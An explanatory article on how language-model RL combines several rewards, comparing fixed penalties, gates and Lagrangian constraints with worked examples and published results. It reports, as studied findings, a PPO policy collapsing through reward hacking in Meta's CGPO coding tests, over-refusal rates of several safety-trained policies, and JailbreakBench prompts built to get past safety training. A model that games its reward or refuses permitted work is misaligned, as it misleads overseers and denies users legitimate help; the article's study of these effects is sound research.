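# Penalties, gates and Lagrangian constraints in multi-objective reinforcement learning for language models

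## Four ways of combining several rewards

In reinforcement learning, a late stage of language model training, the model writes responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Developers usually want responses to have several qualities at once, such as being both helpful and harmless, or both correct and short. Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains the model on scores for several qualities together, which is difficult because the scores can conflict.

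*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of helpfulness and harmlessness in conflict. A user asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a full, well-organized answer, while another refuses and mentions the legal risks. The full answer is better on helpfulness alone, and the refusal is better on harm alone. Faced with the same conflict, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) put helpfulness first in training but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

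### One update with one reward

The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. A reward is a score that training should raise, and a cost is a score that it should keep low. Both are assigned to whole responses. The score may come from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons of responses, or from a program that checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right.

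A raw score gives little indication of whether to make a response more or less likely, because a score of 0.6 may be good on one prompt and poor on another. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than expected. Its sign determines whether the response becomes more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. Some algorithms get the expected score from a critic, a learned model that predicts it.

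Most set-ups also include a KL penalty for moving the policy away from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the penalty is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. If a token has become twice as likely, its penalty is 0.69β. This discourages the policy from producing odd text that exploits errors in the reward model. It is unclear how much the penalty matters. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses a constant of 0.001 and suggests that the penalty may have been unnecessary. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many recipes for training reasoning models now omit it.

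Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a critic, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. In each update, the policy writes a response to every prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores each finished response. The training program adds that score to the last token's reward and subtracts a KL penalty from every token's reward. A token's advantage is the reward that actually came minus the reward the critic predicted. In practice, engineers smooth this estimate over several tokens. The program then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage, lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one, and trains the critic to predict more accurately.

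PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. Write ρ for a token's new probability divided by its old one, and A for its advantage. For each token PPO maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. Take ε = 0.1, the value Dai and colleagues used, and a token whose old probability was 0.20. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once the probability reaches 0.22. If its advantage is negative, it stops rising once the probability has fallen to 0.18. Clipping thus removes the incentive for larger moves, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains. The program typically takes between one and four such steps before it samples fresh responses.

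The critic is expensive, since it is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train when the only score arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which drops the critic and samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 of them in that paper). The group's average score takes the place of the critic's prediction:

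A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. Clipping works as in PPO. The KL penalty moves out of the reward and becomes a separate term in the training objective, so it no longer affects the advantage. Comparing answers to the same prompt also controls for difficulty. Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard theorem and poor for easy arithmetic.

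*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) discusses a request for the electrical details needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The request could come from a fireworks crew or from someone planning harm. Suppose the policy samples four responses, and a helpfulness model gives 0.9 to full specifications, 0.6 to partial specifications, 0.5 to general guidance that points to safety standards, and 0.2 to a bare refusal (the scores are invented). The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. An update on this reward alone makes the full specifications more likely and the refusal less likely.

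If all four responses had scored the same, the standard deviation would be zero and the division undefined. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) sets the standardised value to zero in that case, so the group's scores contribute nothing to the policy update. Some implementations divide by one less than the group size when they compute the standard deviation, which here would shrink all four advantages by about 13 per cent.

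### The four formulas

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) treats optimising several rewards as a set of maximisation problems, one per reward, over the same policy, and notes that in general no policy solves them all. The usual approach is scalarisation, which Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, define as any rule that turns a response's list of scores into one number. Below, R is a reward, C is a cost, and S is a safety score between 0 (a clear violation) and 1 (fully compliant).

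The fixed-weight penalty is

R − νC, with ν fixed

With a fixed penalty, the designer chooses a weight ν before training, and each unit of cost reduces the reward by ν. This method is also called subtractive composite reward, linear scalarisation and, in the Safe RLHF paper, reward shaping. It can be used for length as well as harm. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, adds a length-based reward with an explicit weight.

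The gate is

R if C ≤ t, otherwise 0

A gate grants a response its reward only if its cost is no higher than a threshold t. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) applies the same rule to two rewards, granting one only when the other reaches a set score. The product reward R·S is a smooth version of the gate that scales the reward R by the safety score S, and it becomes a gate when S can only be 0 or 1. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI multiplied helpfulness by safety and incorporated the approach into GPT-5.

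The constrained method is

maximise average R, subject to average C ≤ d

The training program maximises R − λC and adjusts the weight λ as it goes, raising it while the average cost exceeds the constraint threshold d and lowering it while the average is below. The weight λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, state the problem as a maximum over policies and a minimum over λ ≥ 0 of

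average R − λ(average C − d)

In the simplest form, each adjustment adds a small step size times (average C − d) to λ, which never goes below zero. The limit applies to the average, so individual responses may exceed it. Dai and colleagues first wrote the condition for every response, then relaxed it to the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee it for every possible response.

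Separate normalisation is

A = (R − mean R) / sd R − w · (C − mean C) / sd C

Normalise-then-sum standardises each score within the group and then adds the results, with an optional weight w. Plain GRPO on several rewards uses sum-then-normalise, which adds the scores first and then standardises the total. Liu and colleagues use normalise-then-sum, then standardise the combined advantages again across the whole batch so that their scale does not grow with the number of rewards.

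The fireworks responses illustrate the formulas. Let their costs be 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, with ν = 1, a gate threshold of 0.2, S = 1 − C and w = 1.

| Response | R | C | R − C | Gate | R·S | Separately standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Partial specifications | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.10 |
| General guidance | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
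| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.50 |

The last column shows advantages, and the three before it show rewards, which GRPO would still have to standardise. General guidance scores highest in every column. The refusal scores higher than the partial specifications under subtraction and under the gate, but lower in the other two columns.

This result depends on the constants as much as on the formulas, so it supports only weak conclusions. With ν = 0.5, subtraction also ranks the refusal last. With w = 2, separate standardisation moves the refusal up to second place. A gate threshold of 0.5 would rank the partial specifications first.

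The constrained method has no column of its own because its weight moves. While λ equals 1, it scores responses exactly as R − C does. The average cost in this group is 0.375. If the limit were 0.1 and the step size 0.1, λ would rise from 1 to 1.0275, and cost would count for slightly more in the next update. (Real training averages over many more responses than four.)

### Four separate choices

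These methods address different parts of the design, although people often present them as rivals. A designer has to decide how to combine the scores, who sets the weight, where the cost comes from and where to normalise. Most choices about one of these don't determine the others.

If a cost is subtracted from the reward, a large enough reward can make up for any given cost. A gate prevents this when the cost is above a threshold.

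A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that the training procedure adjusts to satisfy a constraint, whereas a person chooses a fixed weight in advance. At any one moment, the two methods use the same formula. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a system to select prompt examples that update a model's facts. It derives its training score, reward minus weighted costs, from the Lagrangian method, but keeps the weights fixed and states that it does not solve a constrained problem. For the KL penalty, early PPO implementations adjusted the weight during training to hit a target distance from the reference model, while most current ones fix it, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

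The methods also differ in where the cost comes from. Dai and colleagues train a cost model, a separate network that scores only harm. The Anthropic researchers instead used a single preference model for helpfulness and harmlessness together. This setup has no explicit ν, but the researchers still had to balance the two goals. When their policies became too cautious, the researchers trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Girgis and colleagues use indicator costs instead of learned ones. An indicator cost is 1 if a response breaks a rule and 0 if it does not, so the threshold d is the permitted rate of violations.

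Where to normalise matters mainly for GRPO, because PPO uses a critic to estimate expected returns and has no group to standardise over. Standardising can change how much a given weight counts, so the choice of where to normalise interacts with the choice of weight.

Working systems mix these choices. Girgis and colleagues combine Lagrange multipliers with normalise-then-sum. Liu and colleagues use separate normalisation with weights and, in some experiments, a gate. This mixing complicates comparisons between methods. When Dai and colleagues compare their system with conventional training on a single preference score, the human labels, the cost model and the multiplier all change. When they compare it with R − νC, using the same kinds of reward and cost model on both sides, the main difference is whether the weight can change during training.

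## The case for subtracting a penalty with a fixed weight

Subtracting a weighted cost, R − νC, is the simplest of the four methods to run. The training program computes one number per response and passes it to PPO or GRPO, which work as they would on a single reward. A Lagrange multiplier adds a second optimisation loop with its own settings. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that multiplier methods are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate.

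Subtraction also gives a signal on every response. In the fireworks example, the gate gives full and partial specifications the same reward, while subtraction ranks the partial ones higher. Even when every response in a group breaks the rule, the policy learns which breaches are worse.

A large reward can outweigh a small penalty, but a designer who knows the range of the scores can set the weight ν high enough to prevent this. If R runs from 0 to 1 and a full violation is scored 1, every full violation ranks below every clean response when ν is above 1. For violations scored 0.5, ν must be above 2.

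The weights are also easy to inspect, so anyone who disagrees with them knows which number to change. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to read another model's internal activations and infer which instructions it received. The reward is the coverage of the true instructions, minus 0.4 times a hallucination score, minus a small penalty for reports that are far too long or too short. Coverage has the larger weight because an auditor can see an invented instruction in the report but cannot see a missing one.

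### A bounded penalty for length

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a widely copied length penalty. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, rises linearly to 1 at 20,480, and stays there.

| Length in tokens | Penalty | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
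| 17,408 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 20,480 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The worst correct answer scores 0 and the best wrong answer scores −1, so a wrong answer cannot outrank a correct one by being shorter.

Adding this penalty raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 38 to 41 per cent. The developers added their techniques one after another, so the three-point gain may depend on the order. An earlier step gained six points by ignoring responses that hit the length limit. The default had been to penalise all of these responses, even when their reasoning was sound.

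### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, built a safety reward at OpenAI from yes-or-no statements about a response, which they call propositions. Examples are that the response contains a short apology, or that it judges the user. A grader, itself a language model, reads the prompt and the response, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a feature φ. Five more features grade the response as a whole, from ideal to containing disallowed content. The total reward is

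R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. There are between 18 and 23 features, depending on whether the prompt calls for an answer, a firm refusal or a gentle one. A feature with a negative weight works as a penalty.

The researchers fitted the weights before reinforcement learning began. For each of about 6,700 prompts they generated four responses of known quality, such as one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. They then chose the weights that minimise the average, over pairs of responses, of

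max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

This loss is zero only when the better response leads by at least 1. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Humans labeled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's prompts.

Human evaluators then compared three policies. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages before it.

| Training data | Avoids unsafe content | Avoids needless refusal | F1 |
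|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The gap between 97.1 and 91.7 comes from comparing two sources of safety feedback. Both safety-trained policies used PPO with the same helpfulness data and safety prompts, but one took its safety feedback from graded rules during reinforcement learning and the other from human comparisons built into the reward model. The two had also learned from different example responses beforehand. Neither policy used a gate or a multiplier, so the comparison does not test addition against either method.

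The human-data baseline also had to be fixed. Its first version refused every harmless request in the evaluation because it had too few comparisons in which an answer beat a refusal. F1 obscures how unsafe the helpfulness-only policy was. On unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, that policy avoided unsafe content 69 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent with rule-based rewards and nearly 100 per cent with human data.

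In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on fixed weights, Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content, and then multiplied them all by ten. As expected, the larger weights moved the policy along the trade-off, raising the share of responses without unsafe content from 96.2 to 98.6 per cent and lowering the share of harmless requests answered from 90.3 to 87.7 per cent. The fitted weights gave 94.5 and 93.7 per cent on the same measures. The paper's results table appears to swap these two column headings, so the figures here follow its text.

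### A hinge in place of a multiplier

A linear penalty keeps paying for lower cost even when the cost is already acceptable. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes what can follow in control tasks: agents stay so far inside the limit that they never reach their goal. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, avoid this with a hinge, a penalty that is zero up to a limit and rises in a straight line beyond it. They drop the adaptive multiplier of Safe RLHF and maximise

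average R − λ · max(0, average C − d)

with λ fixed at a large value.

A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose the best average reward that any policy can earn at average cost c is 2c − c², so that permissive policies earn more, with diminishing returns. Let the limit d be 0.1. A little more cost brings in extra reward at a rate of 2 − 2c, which is 1.8 at the limit. Under a linear penalty the policy settles where this rate equals ν:

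- with ν = 1.6, the average cost is 0.2, twice the limit;
- with ν = 1.8, it is exactly 0.1;
- with ν = 2, it is 0, and so is the reward.

Under the hinge, every λ of 1.8 or more gives an average cost of exactly 0.1. Going above the limit adds more penalty than reward, and going below it doesn't reduce the penalty, which is already zero. The designer therefore only has to find a large enough weight rather than one exact value.

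The value 1.8 is also the Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem. Zhang and colleagues prove the general result, the exact-penalty theorem, that the hinge problem and the constrained problem have the same best policies if the fixed weight is at least as large as the largest multiplier. This result depends on the hinge's kink at the limit. If the penalty were the square of the excess, a weight of 20 would leave the average cost in the example at 0.14, and no finite weight would bring it down to 0.1.

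*CSPO* (2026) notes that the theorem holds only for certain kinked penalties and only under further regularity conditions. The theorem also concerns the best policy, which training may not find. The largest multiplier is unknown in advance, and *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) calls it intractable to estimate. That paper uses a weight of 5, which worked across its simulated tasks.

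Training estimates the next policy's cost from the current policy's samples. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error from doing so grows in proportion to the weight, so choosing an enormous weight to be safe can cause large errors. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving, uses the fixed weight because multipliers oscillate, but acknowledges that its multiplier-based alternative gives stricter safety guarantees.

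Pandit and colleagues prove a looser guarantee that does not involve the multiplier. If no reward exceeds R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy's average cost is at most d + ε. A policy that exceeded the limit d by more than ε would score below R_max − λε, which is zero or less. A policy within the limit is not penalized, so its score equals its reward, which the proof assumes is not negative. If rewards can range from −R_max to R_max, λ must be at least 2R_max/ε.

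In practice the guarantee may be weak. Pandit and colleagues trained with λ = 20 and clipped scores at 50. If rewards came close to that bound, ε would be 2.5, which is above the maximum cost of 1. They say they chose a moderate weight by experiment. As in Safe RLHF, the limit applies to the average, not to each response.

Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the objective. They trained the new cost model on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, whereas the Safe RLHF cost model was also trained on comparisons between responses. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained a language model with each of the four combinations of cost model and objective. They tested these models on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, and human evaluators judged the responses.

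| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Hinge | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Hinge | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The full system cut unsafe responses from 43.0 to 8.5 per cent. The hinge alone accounts for 10.5 points of that improvement with the old cost model and 20.5 points with the new one. On the researchers' own test prompts, the hinge raised the share of safe responses from 64.0 to 70.3 per cent with the old cost model and from 75.3 to 93.6 per cent with the new one.

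This is good evidence for the fixed weight and weaker evidence for the hinge. The training settings give the limit d as −0.4 and −0.5, but the new cost model never scores below 0. If those values are literal, the average cost would always exceed the limit, so the penalty would never switch off and the method would be a plain linear penalty with a weight of 20. The sign may follow a different convention, but the paper does not explain it.

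The size of the weight mattered too. With λ fixed at 30, every response fell in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts stayed unsafe. The second run differed from the first in both the size of the weight and whether it was fixed, so either difference could have caused the failures.

### Formulas in open technical reports

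Published reward formulas from 2025 and 2026 often subtract a penalty for length or repetition, and many also gate on format. These formulas come mainly from developers of open models. *DAPO* criticizes OpenAI and DeepSeek for leaving key training details out of their accounts of the reasoning models o1 and R1.

*Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's first reasoning model, describes a reward with a gate followed by a sum. A response in the wrong format gets 0 and is not graded further. A response in the right format gets 0.1, plus 0.9 if the answer is correct. Mistral then subtracts up to 0.1 for length, using the *DAPO* formula scaled to a tenth, and adds 0.1 if the problem, reasoning and answer are all in the same language.

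Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives a weight of 8/13 to accuracy and 1/13 to a repetition penalty. GRPO standardises the total, so only the ratio of eight to one matters. The accuracy score depends on length. A correct answer scores 1 up to 25,600 tokens, after which the score falls to 0.5 at the maximum of 31,744. A wrong answer scores nearly −1 if it is very short and −0.5 from 3,702 tokens upwards. This is meant to encourage longer reasoning on problems the policy gets wrong, and wrong answers did increase in length faster than correct ones during training.

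Smaller projects vary more. The table below includes *FEVO* (2025), on financial reasoning; *ReasonXL* (2026) and *R3S* (2026), on reasoning in several languages; *OmniSapiens* (2026), on social behaviour; *MAGE* (2026), on agents that play games; and *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), in which a model designs its own training tasks.

| Report | Gate | Added or subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | Wrong format: 0 | Correct +0.9, length up to −0.1, language +0.1 |
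| *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* | Format errors override the accuracy score | Accuracy × 8/13, repetition × 1/13 |
| *FEVO* | Wrong format: −2 | Correct +2, wrong −1.5, mixed language −0.5 |
| *From Trainee to Trainer* | Eight validity checks on the accuracy reward | Length term from 0 to −1, with adaptive weights |
| *ReasonXL* | None | Accuracy × 1.0, repetition × 0.3 |
| *OmniSapiens* | None | Task × 0.8, format × 0.2, length × 0.75 |
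| *MAGE* | None | Task ±10, invalid action −0.5, length up to −1 |
| *R3S* | Format, language and repetition checks: 0 if any fails | Nothing: 1 if correct, 0.1 if wrong |

Some designs combine features of subtracting and gating. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.5 for a missing answer box and 0.3 for going in circles, but sets a minimum total of zero. A response without the box therefore scores zero unless its score before that deduction was above 0.5, much as it would with a gate. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) multiplies the answer score by a length score and gives −2 if the format is wrong.

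*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) explains why a designer might use both a gate and a subtracted penalty for one fault. The system transcribes pages, and its reward combines 34 weighted scores and penalties. When an output is too long, the system gates its content scores and also subtracts a penalty. When an output is too short, the system uses only the gate, because a penalty for shortness could give half a transcribed page a lower reward than an empty output.

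### A weight without a unit

The weight ν sets how many points of reward offset one point of penalty, so its effect depends on the scales of both scores. If a new reward model spreads its scores twice as widely, the same ν counts for half as much. This makes weights from different projects hard to compare. Pandit and colleagues use 20, while *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains therapy chatbots, found that 0.2 was too high.

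Few reports explain how their developers chose a weight, but *TherapyGym* does. Its developers tried safety penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, and settled on 0.1. With no penalty, the rate of safety violations rose from 0.13 to 0.43. At 0.2 and above, training often became unstable, which they connect to total rewards turning negative. GRPO subtracts the group average, so a negative total should not matter by itself. The penalty may instead have outweighed the differences in skill.

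Increasing the weight on a score can lower that score. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to write formal descriptions of workflows, scored on syntax and two other qualities. Raising syntax's share of the weight from a third to 60 per cent lowered the syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662, as the policy collapsed into a narrow range of mostly invalid outputs.

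Searching for a weight can take several training runs. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights when they compared this method with their multiplier. Even a thorough search helps only if some fixed weight can reach the desired trade-off. Some methods reduce this work. Mu and colleagues fit their weights to a particular reward model, so changing the reward model requires a refit, which takes a few minutes. Zhang and colleagues standardise the advantages for reward and cost, and report that one weight then works well across different tasks. Pandit and colleagues still list the choice of λ as a limitation, because it depends on the task.

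Length limits need the same attention. *ReSPO* (2026) keeps the *DAPO* formula but starts the penalty at 4,096 tokens and reaches the full penalty at 8,192. A response of 6,144 tokens loses 0.5 under these settings and nothing under the original ones.

A weight can also become wrong as the policy improves. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) show in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that under GRPO an added length term keeps its influence even when the task reward no longer separates the responses. Suppose correct responses earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and two out of four responses lose 0.1 for length. If only those two are correct, the totals are 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0, which standardise to advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, the same as without the penalty. If all four are correct, the totals are 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1, which standardise to −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the small length penalty determines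 the whole update.

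## The case for gating one reward on another

Some failures make a response's other qualities worthless or even harmful. Clear comments add nothing to a program that crashes, and clear writing makes a bomb-making guide more dangerous. A subtracted penalty handles the second case badly because, among responses that break the rule equally, R − νC is highest for the most useful one. When every sampled response is harmful, training therefore favours the most effective harm. A gate avoids this by giving every harmful response zero reward.

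A gate also removes the need to choose a penalty weight ν. A large ν can keep a high reward from offsetting a violation only if the reward has a known range. Reward models trained on human comparisons have no fixed range, so any choice of ν might be too low. A gate works whatever the range, as long as every response that passes scores higher than every response that fails. If rewards can be negative and failures get 0, for example, a clean response with a reward of −0.3 ranks below a violation.

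The designer still has to pick a threshold, but thresholds often have a meaning outside training. For example, most people can say whether a program should pass all its tests, but few know how many points of helpfulness should offset one point of harm.

### Thresholds, bonuses and products

Besides the all-or-nothing threshold and the more gradual product R·S, a designer can use a conditional bonus. The reward always includes one score and adds a second only if the first is high enough, such as a brevity bonus given only to correct answers. A response that fails the condition still gets more reward the closer it comes to meeting it.

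Designers can combine these forms. *Constraint Decomposition for Multi-Objective Instruction-Following in Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) gives a reward of −5 to any response that scores below 0.7 on a measure that includes safety and tone. For other responses, it adds weighted scores for content and structure, then multiplies the total by a format factor between 0.8 and 1, so bad formatting can remove at most a fifth of the reward.

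The evidence for this design is inconsistent. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, the results table shows accuracy rising from 58.7 to 64.3 per cent when this formula replaces a plain weighted sum. But the text gives the weighted sum's accuracy as 68.2 per cent, which would make this formula worse.

### Llama 2's switch

Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, used an early gate. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. The reward was

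safety score, if the prompt is tagged or the safety score is below 0.15

helpfulness score, otherwise

The training program then rescaled the result and subtracted a KL penalty. The rule uses only one of the two scores for each response, so it needs no weight between them. It also provides a training signal when the gate is closed, because a response with a safety score of 0.10 earns a higher reward than one with 0.05.

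The switch can give a safer response a lower reward. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 receives a reward of 0.14, while a slightly safer response that scores 0.16 on safety and 0.05 on helpfulness receives only 0.05. On tagged prompts, helpfulness does not count, so a careful partial answer receives a higher reward than a bare refusal only if the safety model scores it higher.

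The threshold also missed many unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but 45 per cent of all unsafe responses scored above it. On an untagged prompt, such responses would have received their full helpfulness score.

### Meta's judges

Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta later built a larger system around gates. In *The Perfect Blend* (2024), they argue that one set of weights cannot suit every prompt. Weighting helpfulness at 90 per cent and harmlessness at 10 per cent may work well in safe conversations but lead to risky answers in dangerous ones. Their method, constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO), sorts prompts into five tasks, including general chat, harmful requests, and mathematics and coding. Each task has a suitable reward model and its own judges, which are programs or language models that return pass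 or fail. One judge runs unit tests on code, another checks factual claims against verified data, and another looks for needless refusals.

In the version closest to ordinary reinforcement learning, which the researchers call CRPG, the reward is

σ(r − r_baseline) if every judge passes the response, otherwise 0

Here r is the reward model's score, r_baseline is its score for a stored response to the same prompt, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result estimates the probability that the new response is better than the stored one. Because it is always positive, a response that passes always scores higher than one that fails. A further factor shrinks the reward as the response becomes more likely under the policy than under the reference model, reaching zero at a set limit. This factor serves the same purpose as a KL penalty, but it multiplies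 the reward instead of being subtracted from it.

Two other versions of CGPO use the judges to select training data. CRRAFT discards the responses that fail and fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring response that remains. CODPO trains the policy to prefer the best passing response to the worst failing one. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) restates CGPO as maximising reward under a set of constraints, and notes that CGPO works with many training algorithms.

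Despite its name, CGPO has no Lagrange multiplier. Xu and colleagues left it out to make the method simpler and easier to scale. They kept one set of weights, which determine how much each task contributes to an update.

They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with each version and compared the results with PPO. All figures are percentages. The coding rows show the share of HumanEval problems solved with either zero or four examples in the prompt.

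| Measure | Before RL | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no examples | 15 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| Coding, four examples | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 44 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| Safety violations | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Needless refusals | 16 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

The largest difference is in coding without examples in the prompt, where PPO collapsed and the gated versions improved greatly. Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward model. The PPO policy still solved 66 per cent of the problems when the prompt included examples, so it could still program and had probably stopped writing answers in a form that the tests could run. A judge that runs the code detects this failure immediately.

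The comparison does not isolate the effect of the gate. The PPO baseline had no judges and used one reward model for every task, so the methods differed in the information available during training as well as in the reward formula.

The safety rows also show that having a gate does little by itself to determine the results. All three gated versions used the same prompts, reward models and judges, yet their violation rates ranged from 1 to 5 per cent and their needless refusal rates from 4 to 24 per cent. CRPG, the version that applies the gate most directly, had more violations than PPO.

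### Safe-completion training for GPT-5

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that preceded GPT-5, learned to judge from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show how brittle this judgement was with two versions of the fireworks request that ask for the same current, battery and wiring. o3 answered the neutral version in full and refused the other, which began by asking how to light the charge "at a distance". GPT-5 declined to give figures even for the neutral version. It pointed to professional fireworks standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers.

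This behaviour comes from safe-completion training, which rates the response instead of the user's apparent intent. It has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, a reasoning model receives each prompt together with the relevant safety policy and chooses one of three kinds of reply:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless;
- high-level guidance without operational detail, if the content is restricted but not banned;
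- a refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives, if no part of the request is safe to fulfil.

A judge model removes unsafe examples. The model being trained then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompt alone, without the safety policy.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with two reward models, each of which reads the prompt and the final response. The safety score s is 1 for a fully compliant response and 0 for a severe or definite violation, with values in between for borderline or minor violations. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1, and it can be high for either of two reasons. Direct helpfulness is how well the response does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is how well it supports the user's well-being and underlying goals, for instance through safe alternatives or a clear, well-reasoned refusal. The reward is

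r = h · s

OpenAI also changed what counts as a violation. Its old policy on illicit behaviour depended largely on whether the user asked for advice on wrongdoing. The new one depends on whether the response would make harm materially easier, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not targeted instructions. If the user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should still refuse.

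To test the approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model. Both had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, but one was trained with refusals and the other with safe-completions. They sampled four completions from each model for each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of which concerned illicit behaviour. An automated grader marked each response safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. Another rated the severity of the unsafe ones.

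| User's apparent intent | Safety, compared with refusal training | Helpfulness of safe responses | Severity of unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Shift from moderate to low or negligible |
| Dual-use (unclear) | Higher | Slightly higher | Shift from moderate to low or negligible |
| Malicious | Similar overall, slightly lower on illicit requests | More than 1 point higher | Fewer high, more low |

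The researchers think most of the extra failures on malicious illicit requests were of low severity. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the refusal model and roughly half a point more helpful.

Human reviewers broadly agreed with the graders. The reviewers compared the two models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's responses safe or borderline safe, against 87 per cent of the refusal model's, and found a third fewer clearly unsafe responses from the safe-completion model. They judged its response more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal model's more helpful in 30 per cent.

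The gap was wider between the released models. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. Of GPT-5's unsafe responses to the biological prompts, 14.7 per cent were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. But these models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

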